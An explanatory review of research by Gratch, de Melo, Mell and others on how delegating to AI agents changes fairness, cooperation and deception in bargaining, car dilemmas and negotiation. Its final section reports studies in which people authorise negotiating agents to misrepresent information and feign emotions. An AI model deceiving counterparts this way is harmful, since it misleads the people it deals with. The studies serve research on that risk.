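# Jonathan Gratch on acting through AI agents: fairness, deception and the power to harm

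## Two predictions about delegation, and the first bargaining experiments (2016–2018)

Jonathan Gratch is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who studies how people deal with machines and, since the mid-2010s, how they deal with one another through machines. He began the work on delegation with Celso de Melo, then at the university's Institute for Creative Technologies, and Stacy Marsella of Northeastern University. They asked whether people choose differently when they instruct a machine than when they act themselves.

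In their experiments, a person (the principal) has a machine (the agent) act for them. The agent deals with a counterpart, who may be another person or another person's agent. The principal "programs" the agent by giving it high-level instructions in advance, not by writing code. The researchers kept the agents' autonomy to a minimum, so a change in behaviour would come from the principal and not from the machine.

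### Why an agent might make people more selfish, or fairer

Research on human intermediaries gave good reason to expect that delegation would make people more selfish. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone else to decide. Recipients got significantly less when intermediaries decided, and in many cases close to nothing. On this account, people delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for a selfish act. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) give the example of drug companies, which prefer to raise prices steeply through an intermediary. Consumers then react with less anger than when the company raises the price itself.

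A broader version of the argument is based on psychological distance, which is how remote another person or event feels socially, in time or in space. In earlier experiments, people gave less to others under full anonymity and more to friends than to strangers. An agent stands between the principal and the counterpart, so it should add distance and make the principal less generous.

The opposite prediction is based on when people decide. People who program an agent must decide in advance how it will respond to every offer it might receive, whereas people who bargain for themselves can react to each offer as it arrives. Programming an agent therefore requires a rule that works across all possible offers, and a social norm such as an even split provides one. Experimental economists already had a procedure with the same structure, the strategy method, in which people state in advance what they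 would do in every possible case. Several studies had found that it made people stick more closely to fairness norms.

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch first argued for this side in *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), relying mostly on reputation. An agent is a lasting representation of its owner's values and may meet many counterparts, so the owner has a reason to make it behave decently. The paper also draws on construal level theory, which holds that distance makes people think about a situation more abstractly. Several studies had found that people who take this "big picture" view cooperate more. Distance could therefore make people more principled as well as more selfish, and only an experiment could show which effect was larger.

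### The 2016 experiment

The test used two bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the responder rejects it. A purely self-interested responder would accept any amount above zero, so a purely self-interested proposer would offer the minimum. In practice, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders usually reject offers of around 20 percent. The impunity game has the same rules except that the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer, so the proposer has no financial reason to avoid rejection.

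For the 2016 paper, de Melo and colleagues recruited 194 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant earned $2 and, in each game, proposed how to divide 20 tickets for a $30 lottery with a counterpart. The 2 × 2 × 2 design varied whether participants made the offer themselves or programmed an agent to make it, whether the counterpart was supposedly another participant or an agent acting for one, and which game was played, with each participant playing one round of each. The counterpart was always the same computer script, as the researchers told participants afterwards. According to the 2018 article, the script accepted any offer of 10 tickets or more, accepted 8 or 9 tickets three times in four and 4 to 7 tickets one time in four, and rejected anything lower.

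Participants who used an agent offered 7.09 tickets on average, against 6.33 for those who acted directly (p = .042), contrary to the prediction based on distance. But participants also offered 7.13 tickets to humans and only 6.29 to agents representing humans (p = .027), as distance would predict. Using an agent therefore seemed to make people more generous, but also to make others less generous towards them.

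Both effects are small. Using an agent raised offers by about three quarters of a ticket out of 20 and explained roughly 2 percent of the variation in offers after accounting for the other factors (partial η² = .022). The participants' own dispositions mattered much more. Those whose social value orientation inclined them to cooperate offered 8.01 tickets, while those inclined to serve themselves offered 5.41. The game mattered even more. Offers averaged 8.27 in the ultimatum game and 5.15 in the impunity game, so fear of rejection presumably explains much of the generosity in the ultimatum game. The researchers found no sign that the benefit of using an agent differed between the two games (p = .489). This is some evidence that programming did more than make people cautious, but with p-values this close to .05, it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

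What happens when both sides use agents? The published averages allow a rough answer, if one assumes that the two effects simply add:

| Average offer, in tickets (calculated) | To a human | To an agent representing a human |
|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 6.75 | 5.91 |
| Acting through an agent | 7.51 | 6.67 |

On these figures, two people dealing directly and two people dealing entirely through agents end up with almost the same result, 6.75 and 6.67 tickets. The gain in fairness appears only when just one side delegates. However, the four values are calculated rather than measured. People who program an agent may stop caring whether they face a human or a machine, or they may care more. The statistical interactions that de Melo and colleagues report all involve the type of game or social value orientation, and none directly tests whether the effect of having an agent depends on facing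 one.

### Responders who refuse unfair offers

The 2018 journal article reported four experiments, which de Melo and colleagues also summarised in a two-page conference paper that year. The experiment with proposers looks like a reanalysis of the 2016 data, because the design is identical, the sample is 197 instead of 194, and the average ultimatum offer is 8.27 in both. The 2016 and 2018 versions should therefore count as one result. The other three experiments were new.

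| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Acting directly | Through an agent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers | 197 | Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 | partial η² = .021 |
| Responders | 198 | Unfair offers accepted | 62% | 39% | partial η² = .088 |
| Responders, with strategy method | 300 | Unfair offers accepted | 60% | 45% | partial η² = .034 |
| Multi-issue bargaining | 96 | Negotiations ending in agreement | 44% | 23% | r = .215 |

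In the first experiment with responders, the scripted proposer always offered 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. Participants either answered the offer when it came or told their agent beforehand which offers to accept. Those with agents turned down far more of these low offers, and the effect was several times larger than for proposers.

In these studies, De Melo and colleagues use "fairer" in the sense conventional in behavioural economics, where a fair person makes even offers and refuses uneven ones. A responder who refuses 2 tickets out of 20 upholds this norm but gets nothing. The proposer also gets nothing in the ultimatum game, but keeps their share in the impunity game. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, in *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (2017), defend these losses by arguing that fairness leads to fewer rejected offers in the long run, and so to greater social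 welfare. That is plausible, but their proposers were scripts that could not learn, and nobody measured long-run outcomes.

The disadvantage is clearest in the bargaining experiment. Participants played a seller of mobile phones who had to agree on a price, a warranty period and a financing term with a buyer. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the seller. Points were converted into lottery tickets, and a failed negotiation earned none. The scripted buyer opened with an offer worth 30 points to the seller and gradually raised it to 140 by the sixth and last round. Participants in the agent condition programmed their agents by example. They saw three sample offers for each of seven rounds, accepted or countered each one, and were told that machine learning would extend their answers to other cases. Their agents lowered their demands by 80 points over the negotiation, compared with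 266 for people who bargained directly, and were still asking for 484 points at the end, compared with 307. More than three quarters of the agent negotiations ended with no deal.

It is hard to say whether this is fairness or just toughness. The sellers did not know what the deal was worth to the buyer, and every participant faced the same stingy buyer, so we can't tell how their agents would have treated a reasonable one. The article's introduction cites an earlier negotiation study by Barbara Grosz and colleagues, in which people programmed their agents to be more demanding, as evidence that programming can make people less fair. But for the phone negotiation, the article uses the same finding to support its prediction that agents will hold out against an unfair buyer.

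### The same result without a machine

Someone who acts through an agent uses a machine and also decides in advance, and the experiment with 300 participants separated these two factors. A third group of responders had no agent but reported in advance which of the possible offers, from 0 to 20 tickets, they would accept. They accepted 46 percent of the unfair offers, almost the same as the 45 percent among people who programmed an agent. Both groups differed from those who answered in the moment (p = .018 in each case).

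The 2017 paper reached a similar result with a different method. Among 145 participants, those who instructed an agent accepted 37 percent of unfair offers, those who gave the same instructions to another person accepted 38 percent, and those who played directly accepted 53 percent. The design helps to explain why these results look so unlike those of Hamman and colleagues. Their principals handed the decision itself to an intermediary, and with it some of the responsibility, whereas the principals in the 2017 experiment ticked a box for every possible offer and left their representative, human or machine, nothing to decide. On that reading, the effect of delegation depends on how much of the choice the principal gives away. No single experiment here varied that, and de Melo and colleagues explicitly left different degrees of autonomy to future work.

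Gratch and his co-authors revised their explanation as the evidence changed. In 2016 they had attributed the fairness to concern for reputation. By 2018 they thought this unlikely, since participants were anonymous and met each counterpart only once, though the 2016 participants had been just as anonymous. They now preferred the idea that programming makes people deliberate over all the cases. This explanation fits responders well but proposers less well, because a proposer's program consisted of a single offer, with no range of cases to reconcile, and the strategy-method experiment did not include proposers.

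They also argued that programming increased fairness despite greater psychological distance, because participants with agents scored higher on a scale of such distance (3.20 against 2.70, out of 7). This evidence is weak, because seven of the scale's eight questions ask about closeness, such as how well one could relate to the counterpart, and the article describes averaging the answers without mentioning that any were reversed. If none were reversed, a higher score would mean that participants felt closer to their counterparts, and the result would not conflict with the distance prediction.

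Economists have often tested whether deciding in advance generally makes people reject bad offers, and they disagree. In *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, Chen and Schonger (2023) randomly assigned ultimatum responders either to decide in advance, which is called the strategy method, or to respond to an actual offer. Acceptance was about 20 percentage points lower under the strategy method online, and 18 points lower in a laboratory, once they had controlled for the size of the offer. They think that the answer a person gives for one case can affect how that person feels about another, even if the first case never arises. For instance, someone may dislike stating that they would accept very little.

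However, Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons and found no difference in 16, a clear difference in four and mixed results in nine. In all five studies of punishment or rejection that they counted, people punished less when they decided in advance, the reverse of the pattern in Gratch's experiments. The largest and most recent test, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), was an online experiment with more than 8,000 participants. The strategy method left the rejection of unfair offers unchanged and reduced the rejection of fair ones, apparently by reducing mistakes. That experiment used a miniature ultimatum game with only two possible offers, whereas de Melo and colleagues gave responders 21 to consider. A longer list may prompt more thought about consistency, which could explain the different results. But Brandts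 and Charness's survey offers little support for this explanation, since they found differences between the methods more often when people had fewer cases to decide.

So deciding in advance does not always make people fairer. The evidence is stronger for a narrower finding, that people who programmed an agent and people who only wrote down their answers behaved alike under identical conditions. This makes it hard to attribute the fairer behavior to the machine.

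### What the authors advised designers to do

De Melo and colleagues acknowledged that, on a first reading, the 2016 results suggest that people who send an agent to deal with humans are "doubly disadvantaged", because they offer more and receive less. They preferred to see two opportunities for designers. The first is to let users customise their agents, because instructing an agent brings out a concern for fairness. The 2017 paper contrasts this with agents that follow predefined strategies. The second is to keep the human behind an agent visible to the other side, or to stress a shared group or common values, so that counterparts treat the agent as they would treat its owner. De Melo and colleagues extended the advice to robots and self-driving cars, and studied cars in their next major experiments, published in 2019.

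The experiments support this advice only in part. They compared programming an agent with acting in person, but not with using an agent whose maker had already chosen the settings, which is the alternative a designer faces. They also did not vary how visible the human behind an agent was. People made lower offers to agents, but as responders they accepted unfair offers from agents and from humans at about the same rate (52 and 50 percent), so the disadvantage of being represented by a machine may not extend beyond the first offer. A user who can customise an agent can also do so for purposes other than fairness, such as using the deceptive tactics that Mell, Lucas and Gratch began to study in 2018.

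## Programming a self-driving car to cooperate: the 2019 PNAS paper

In the bargaining experiments, a selfish choice harmed a single counterpart. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, asked whether programming an agent also makes people more considerate when selfishness harms a whole group. Their five experiments, with 1,225 participants in total, used a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The agent was a self-driving car.

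### The air-conditioning dilemma

Participants imagined travelling in a car that came to a stop, and decided whether to turn on the air conditioning. Turning it on made the ride more comfortable, while leaving it off saved energy and helped the environment. Three other players faced the same decision at the same time, and none of them could communicate. In the first experiment, half the participants decided when the car stopped and half programmed the decision in advance. Everyone went through the scenario ten times.

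A later article by the same researchers, *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), gives example payoffs for a similar four-player dilemma. If everyone is selfish, each player gets 8 points. A lone cooperator gets 4 while the others get 12, and if everyone cooperates, each gets 16. The table applies these payoffs to the air-conditioning dilemma, on the assumption that they rise in equal steps between the published cases.

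| Cars with air conditioning off | Points for leaving it off | Points for turning it on | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 56 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

If two of the other three players leave their air conditioning off, a player gets 16 points by turning it on and 12 by leaving it off. But leaving it off gives each of the other three an extra 4 points, so the group total rises from 48 to 56. Whatever the others do, a player who cooperates by leaving it off loses 4 points, and the rest of the group gains 12. A purely self-interested player would therefore always turn it on, and four such players would end up with half the points they would have had if they had all cooperated.

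As in the bargaining studies, a computer script played the counterparts. The experiments can therefore show how individuals behave when they program a car, but not how well a group of them would do.

### The five experiments

The researchers recruited 96 participants online in the United States for the first experiment. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People*, those who programmed their cars were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off than those who drove themselves. Participants' social value orientation did not change the effect. But with about 48 people in each condition, the experiment would probably detect only a large difference between cooperative and self-serving people, so it is weak evidence that programming affects them equally.

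The other experiments used larger samples. According to Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, in the second experiment, which was designed to find the cause, programming made the selfish short-term reward less salient, and this was associated with more cooperation. In the third, participants could reprogram their cars during the interaction, and they still cooperated more than people who drove themselves.

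In the fourth experiment, the researchers varied whether the counterparts behaved cooperatively or competitively. Participants changed their programs in response, but programming increased cooperation in both cases. People who program a car therefore react to others much as drivers do, rather than simply following a fixed principle. They just start out more cooperative than drivers.

The fifth experiment presented the dilemma in abstract form, without cars. The effect appeared again, so it doesn't depend on driving or environmental values. It may not depend on machines either, since people in the earlier ultimatum experiments behaved the same way when they only wrote down their answers in advance.

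*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a paper from outside the group, also provides some support. In it, participants who programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance again cooperated more than those who interacted directly.

### Is the short-term reward really the cause?

The 2019 paper states with little hedging that programming makes selfish short-term rewards less salient, "and that encourages cooperation". The evidence for the first half of this claim is good. If researchers randomly assign people to program or to drive, and the programmers pay less attention to the immediate reward, programming is very likely the reason.

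It is harder to establish that people cooperate more because the reward is less salient. Programming might also change something else that both draws attention away from the reward and increases cooperation. More careful deliberation is an obvious candidate, and de Melo and colleagues had preferred that explanation for their bargaining results a year earlier. To separate the two, an experiment would have to change how salient the reward is without changing when or how people decide. Until someone does this, it is safer to treat reward salience as a plausible part of the explanation than as the established cause.

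Pacific Standard illustrates "short-term reward" with a driver at a stoplight who reflexively turns on the air conditioning to feel less hot. But the participants were sitting at computers, and the simulation didn't make them hot, so they must have been tempted by the payoff or the imagined comfort. Real discomfort might make the difference between programming and driving larger, because it would affect only the person in the car. It might also lead people to override their programs more often.

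The reprogramming experiment is probably the most informative about the cause. Its results make it unlikely that people cooperate only because a program binds them to their first decision. Inertia is still one possible explanation. A program stays in place until somebody changes it, while a driver has to choose again at every stop, so a generous first choice may last longer in a program even when changing it is easy.

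### Surprise at the result, and advice about who should program

In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), a press release about the paper, Gratch said he had expected people to be more selfish when an AI represented them, and that the result surprised him. He presumably formed that expectation before the bargaining experiments, since he, de Melo and Marsella had already predicted in a 2016 paper that agents would make people fairer.

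The authors concluded that it may be possible to design autonomous machines that contribute to a more cooperative society. In their experiments the car's owner made the decision, but they cautioned that in practice such decisions "may be distributed across multiple stakeholders with competing interests", including governments and manufacturers. In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, de Melo made the same point and described advance programming as an opportunity to promote cooperation.

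The caveat considerably limits the practical value of the result. If a carmaker ships a comfortable default that most owners never change, those owners skip the reflection that the experiments studied. Like the bargaining studies, the experiments also did not compare owners' choices with a manufacturer's.

### Injury instead of comfort

The 2021 article examined choices involving physical harm rather than comfort. Participants programmed a car that enters a tunnel and finds five pedestrians crossing the road. The car could swerve into the wall, which endangered the driver, or continue towards the pedestrians. Most earlier studies of such dilemmas had described the outcome as certain death. De Melo and colleagues instead gave a probability of serious injury, possibly including death, and presented the choice as a group dilemma with three other car owners. The study shows how much participants'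 stated choices depend on how the situation is described. Because every participant programmed a car, it can't show whether programming makes people more willing to sacrifice themselves.

In the first of four experiments, 94 people faced scenarios in which the driver and the pedestrians ran the same risk, from 10 to 90 percent. Participants swerved less often as the risk rose (p = .001, partial η² = .047). Someone trying to minimise the expected number of injuries would have no reason to change, because five people were in danger on one side and one on the other at every level of risk. Because participants protected themselves more as the danger grew, studies that present only certain death may underestimate how often people would accept a smaller risk for the sake of others.

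The second experiment, with 276 people, varied the two risks independently. Participants swerved more often when the driver's risk was low (partial η² = .333) and when the pedestrians' risk was high (partial η² = .275). These effects look much larger than those in the bargaining experiments, but each participant saw all nine combinations, which makes the differences between them obvious and reduces statistical noise. The researchers also varied whether participants decided as the car's owner or as its manufacturer, and found no significant effect. This slightly weakens the caveat in the 2019 paper, though participants only imagined being a manufacturer and did not risk losing real customers.

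Another 111 people could program the car to always swerve, never swerve, or swerve only if the pedestrians' risk exceeded a threshold. The threshold rose with the driver's risk (p < .001, partial η² = .077) but remained below it, so participants were willing to swerve even when the pedestrians were in less danger than they were themselves. De Melo and colleagues call swerving the "utilitarian" choice, but acknowledge that this label is doubtful when the pedestrians face little risk. If the driver's risk is 90 percent and each pedestrian's is 10 percent, swerving causes 0.9 expected injuries and driving on causes 0.5. On this simple count, a utilitarian would swerve only if each pedestrian's risk exceeded 18 percent.

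The last experiment tested conformity among 200 participants. The driver's risk was always 90 percent. The researchers told one group that 55, 70 or 85 percent of people in previous studies had supposedly chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and told the other group that 5, 20 or 35 percent had. Participants also saw three scripted drivers behave accordingly. Those who saw others sacrifice themselves were more willing to do so (p = .001, partial η² = .059), but many people in the other group still chose the wall. This contradicts a prediction by Gogoll and Müller, who argued in 2017 that owners would all end up protecting themselves and that an outside institution should therefore impose the ethical setting.

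It is less clear whether the study refutes them. No participant risked an injury, and de Melo and colleagues attached no payoffs to the choices in most of the study. They note that earlier research found people approve of cars that sacrifice the driver to save more lives but would rather buy one that protects them. Gogoll and Müller worry about what owners would do with a real car, and a choice on a screen may be closer to approving of a car than to buying one.

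The PNAS paper nonetheless advises manufacturers to give owners some control, within limits set by manufacturers and governments, and to build cars that assess risks and make them transparent. USC Viterbi's *What might sheep and driverless cars have in common* (2021) adds that legislators should know how vehicles might be programmed, and that public campaigns could tell owners that their peers had chosen self-sacrifice. Such campaigns could backfire, because participants conformed to selfish majorities as well as generous ones. An honest campaign would help only if most owners had chosen to protect others.

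### Do groups of agents do better?

Experiments with real groups are a stricter test than those with scripted counterparts. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put participants in groups of six and gave each 40 units of experimental money. In each of ten rounds, members could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common account. Everyone kept their remaining money if the account reached 120 units, and otherwise had a 90 percent chance of losing it.

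An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each member with 20. If the group misses the target, a member who contributed nothing has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40 units, which is worth 4 on average. Members are therefore better off if the group reaches the target, but each would prefer the others to pay for it.

Eight of the 12 groups that played directly reached the target. When participants instead chose one of five ready-made agents, labelled only by letter, 13 of 15 groups reached it. When participants set the agent's rules themselves, 7 of 8 groups did. The ready-made agents worked as well as the customised ones, so the benefit seems to come from choosing a strategy in advance rather than writing it in detail.

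These numbers are small, however. Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, and Fisher's exact test on the published counts gives a p-value of about .20 for the difference from direct play. The groups that played directly also came from an earlier experiment by the same team, so other differences between the sessions could have contributed to the gap.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues interpret the agents as commitment devices. A person who watches others contribute little may feel betrayed and stop contributing, whereas an agent keeps to its instructions. In the 2019 paper's explanation, programming instead changes what people want to do at the start. Both could be true, but the commitment explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that people who could reprogram their cars at any time still cooperated more. It also has to account for why most participants said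 they would rather play for themselves next time.

A larger experiment by an overlapping team complicates the earlier findings. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studied 460 people in 115 groups of four. Groups that missed the target of 80 units faced only a 50 percent risk of loss, so contributing a fair share was worth the same on average as contributing nothing to a failing group. Participants played once and then, unexpectedly, again with the same group. Those with agents could revise them between the two games but not during one.

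When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 units per round, groups with agents contributed more than groups who played directly, in both the first game (p = .006) and the second (p = .024). When players could also contribute 1 or 3, the totals did not differ significantly. With both sets of options, people with agents contributed in more rounds, and in this sense the experiment confirms that delegation makes people more cooperative.

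But the groups with agents succeeded less often. Across both versions of the first game, 42 of 71 groups with agents reached the target, compared with 37 of 44 that played directly. The gap came from the version with five options, in which 91 percent of the direct groups succeeded and around half of the groups with agents did. People who played directly could see how much was missing and adjust. Agents followed rules that their principals had written without knowing what the other agents would do. Committing to rules in advance protects cooperation from anger, but it also prevents small corrections, and some groups overshot the target while others fell just short.

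Agents seemed to help people recover from failure. Participants whose agents had been in a failed group raised their contributions in the second game much more than those whose groups had succeeded. Only seven groups failed while playing directly, but they tended to contribute less the next time than groups that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may interpret a low contribution as a mistake in someone's program rather than as selfishness, or may be calmer when they decide.

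### When the machine shares the driving

In all these experiments, the agent carries out a choice that its principal has already made. With driver-assistance systems, by contrast, the person is still driving while the machine takes over some of the decisions. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people drove small robotic cars over the internet in a game where one driver could give way to the other.

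Automatic braking made people give way more often, but Shirado and colleagues concluded that, overall, safety systems can weaken reciprocity, the norm by which one driver gives way now and the other returns the favour later. They write that such norms "can collapse when people are allowed to leave their coordination decisions to machines".

The two experiments measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 one. De Melo and colleagues measured how often a person makes a sacrifice for the group, while the robotic car experiment tested whether two people learn to take turns. Turn-taking requires each driver to notice a concession and treat it as deliberate, which is harder if a machine may have made it. Participants also had different amounts of control. Someone who programs the air conditioning has to decide what the car should do, while a driver with an assistant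 can avoid deciding. Using an assistant is closer to using the human intermediaries in Hamman and colleagues' experiments, who made people less generous.

In a follow-up, *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether the artificial setting had affected the results. They compared physical robotic vehicles with virtual ones among 240 people in 120 pairs, using the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Greater realism encouraged reciprocity, but AI assistance still pushed people towards self-centred driving. The air-conditioning experiments were entirely virtual, so people in real cars might be more considerate of one another even without programming, which would leave less for programming to improve.

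## When people authorise their agents to deceive: the negotiation studies of 2018–2020

Participants in the bargaining and driving experiments decided how much to keep for themselves, but they had no opportunity to lie, which negotiators usually have. Gratch studied deception with Johnathan Mell, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues Gale Lucas and Sharon Mozgai.

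In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) begin by asking whether people who can decide how much their agent lies will make it honest. People should do so if programming an agent makes them fairer, but they often instruct lawyers and other human representatives to behave less than ethically for them.

Economists had already found something similar in experiments with real lies. Erat (2013), in *Avoiding lying*, reported that many people hired someone to lie for them even though they could have lied themselves, and that more did so when the lie was more harmful to its victim. Gawn and Innes (2019), in *Lying through others*, found that people were more willing to lie through a delegate than directly, even after controlling for the wish to avoid making the decision. This suggests that the principal does not have to hand over the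 choice, as principals did in Hamman and colleagues' experiments on sharing money. It may be enough for someone else to deliver the lie, which an AI agent can also do.

### A questionnaire about what an agent may do

To measure what people would let an agent do, Mell and colleagues wrote the Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory, or ANTI. It lists 17 tactics, which people rate from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). They adapted it from a scale in Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue's *Extending and testing a five factor model* (2000), in which business students rated how appropriate they found 30 deceptive tactics. Mell and colleagues also saw the inventory as a simple way to program an agent, since the ratings limit its conduct without specifying which offers it should accept.

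| Subscale | Tactics | Example | Part of "deception"? | Average rating, Study 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | 3 | Open with a demand far above what you hope to get | No | 5.18 |
| Misrepresentation | 3 | Deny true information that weakens your position | Yes | 3.69 |
| Withholding information | 3 | Hide your real bottom line | Yes | 5.09 |
| Negative emotion | 4 | Express anger strategically to extract concessions | Yes | 3.40 |
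| Positive emotion | 4 | Make the counterpart think the agent likes them | No | 4.87 |

The deception score is the average of the ten tactics in the middle three subscales. People who accept one of these tactics tend to accept the others (α = .88), but some tactics are more serious than others. Hiding one's bottom line is ordinary bargaining, and participants found withholding information almost as acceptable as tough bargaining. An average of about 4 therefore combines fairly wide acceptance of withholding information with much greater reluctance to lie. The score also leaves out pretending to like the counterpart, although this too is dishonest when software does it.

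### Novices and experienced negotiators

In Study 1, 741 people recruited through Mechanical Turk rated their own negotiating experience and then imagined negotiating for something important, such as a car or a house. The researchers told some that they would program an agent to negotiate for them and others that they would negotiate themselves. People endorsed deception more when an agent would negotiate (mean 4.17) than when they would negotiate themselves (mean 3.86, p = .001), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

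Programming an agent raised endorsement of deception mainly among inexperienced negotiators. Among people who imagined negotiating for themselves, endorsement rose with experience (β = .23, p < .001). Among those programming an agent, experience made little difference (β = .08, p = .13). These coefficients imply that programming an agent raised endorsement by roughly half a point for someone one standard deviation below average in experience, and by about a tenth of a point for someone one standard deviation above average.

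Lucas suggests that novices may lack the confidence to use such tactics themselves, or feel too uncomfortable doing so, but "have no problem programming an agent to do that" (quoted in the university's press release, Blumenthal (2020), *When Bots Do the Negotiating*). This is plausible, but nobody measured confidence or discomfort. The statistical evidence for the role of experience (p = .04) is also weaker than the evidence for the overall difference, and the researchers did not separately test whether having an agent made a difference among novices.

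Another problem with interpreting Study 1 is that Mell and colleagues compared the two groups only on the combined deception score. If people programming an agent also gave higher ratings to tough bargaining and friendliness, they may have just wanted their agent to have more options. The wording may also have affected the ratings. The article prints the 17 items only in a version about what an "agent" does, and "authorize" is an odd word for something people would do themselves.

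Study 2 repeated the procedure with 173 people and added questions about whether their past negotiations had been pleasant or unpleasant. Participants again endorsed deception more for an agent, 4.00 against 3.74, but the difference was not significant (p = .18). This is weak evidence against Study 1, because a sample of 173 had less than a 40 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as Study 1's. The two estimates are similar, and combining them gives a difference of about 0.3 points.

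Answers to the new questions did not support the researchers' suspicion that experienced negotiators endorse deception because they have had more bad experiences. Participants with more experience reported better experiences (r = .51), and the quality of past negotiations was, on its own, unrelated to endorsement of deception (r = −.05). Only when Mell and colleagues controlled for the amount of experience did they find that people with worse experiences tended to endorse deception more (β = −.29 for positive experience, p = .001).

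That could mean that bad experiences make people less scrupulous. It could also mean that people who deceive others have less pleasant negotiations.

### Ten minutes with a tough negotiator

Study 3 tested whether a bad experience changes people's instructions. All 190 participants in the analysis first programmed an agent with the ANTI, supposedly to negotiate with other participants. They then spent ten minutes negotiating for themselves against what they believed was another person's agent, and filled in the ANTI again.

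The negotiation took place on IAGO, the Interactive Arbitration Guide Online, a web platform that Mell and Gratch had built for such experiments. The two sides divided 20 items, and each knew only what the items were worth to itself. They could exchange offers, ready-made phrases, questions about preferences and displays of emotion. An animated figure represented the agent.

Each participant negotiated with one of four agents, each either tough or fair and either nice or nasty. The tough agents began by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly, while the fair ones offered even splits and considered the participant's preferences. The nice and nasty agents differed only in their language and emotional displays. When a participant complained about an offer, the nasty fair agent replied "Well, so does your face!", while the nice one apologised and asked again about preferences. None of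 the agents lied, and all answered questions about their preferences.

Tough agents earned an average of 36.6 points and left participants with 24.7, while fair agents earned 32.0 and left participants with 30.0. Nastiness had no effect on the points or on endorsement of deception.

*Welcome to the Real World*, a 2018 conference paper by Mell, Lucas and Gratch, had already reported this experiment. The average deception scores and test statistics are the same, and the 2020 article acknowledges that some of its results come from the earlier paper. The two publications therefore report the same result, and the later one is not a replication. The 2018 paper does, however, give separate results for the different kinds of deception.

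| Endorsement | Tough agent: before | Tough agent: after | Fair agent: before | Fair agent: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 3.50 |
| All deception, including withholding | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.99 |

Deception scores rose among people who met tough agents and fell among those who met fair ones, and the difference between these changes was significant (p = .02). On its own, the fall was significant (p = .03) but the rise was not (p = .16). The average across all participants was 4.18 both before and after.

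That is hard to reconcile with how Mell and colleagues describe the experiment. In the results, they report the p-value of .16 and write that endorsement "tended to increase", but in the discussion they describe participants who "forsake their qualms and embrace deception" and who "became more vicious, not less". Press accounts repeated the stronger version. The university's press release listed a negative experience of as little as ten minutes among the conditions that make people willing to deceive. Young (2020) reported the rise after tough agents without qualification in *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics*, published in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*.

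Meeting tough agents may still have made people more willing to endorse lying. Their endorsement of lies rose by 0.46 points, about twice as much as their combined score. Endorsement of withholding information fell across all participants, from 5.19 to 4.91, which lowered the combined score. (The 2020 discussion lists withholding among the tactics whose endorsement rose, which contradicts the 2018 analysis of the same data.) Neither publication tests the rise in lying separately, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

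The tough agents also did not make people more willing to use tough bargaining, the only tactic those agents had demonstrated, so simple imitation is an unlikely explanation. Mell and colleagues suggest that people retaliate against hard treatment without distinguishing between hard bargaining and deceit.

The whole pattern calls for caution because people who met fair agents had started out 0.20 points higher than the others. Some of the change may therefore be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average when measured again. A control group that filled in the questionnaire twice without negotiating would have helped to rule this out.

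The other concern is that some participants are missing from the analysis, which included 110 people who had met tough agents but only 80 who had met fair ones. The 2018 paper reports negotiation scores for 225 people, and only the averages for the fair agents changed between the two versions. The 35 people missing from the later version had therefore probably all met fair agents. If they differed from those who remained, the significant fall is less reliable than it appears.

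### Authorising a lie and telling one

Study 3 cannot show whether agents make people more deceptive, because every participant programmed one. Only Studies 1 and 2 compared programming an agent with acting directly, and their negotiations were imaginary. All three studies measured what people would authorise, not whether anybody lied.

Later work on IAGO gives some reason to trust people's reports about themselves. In Jahan and Mell (2024), *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality*, participants negotiated and then rated how truthful they had been. For 64 of them, the researchers also had records of whether they had lied about their preferences or about having an alternative deal. Those who had lied rated themselves as less truthful (p = .014 on the more cautious of two tests). But admitting to a lie afterwards is different from predicting one, and these participants negotiated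 for themselves rather than through an agent.

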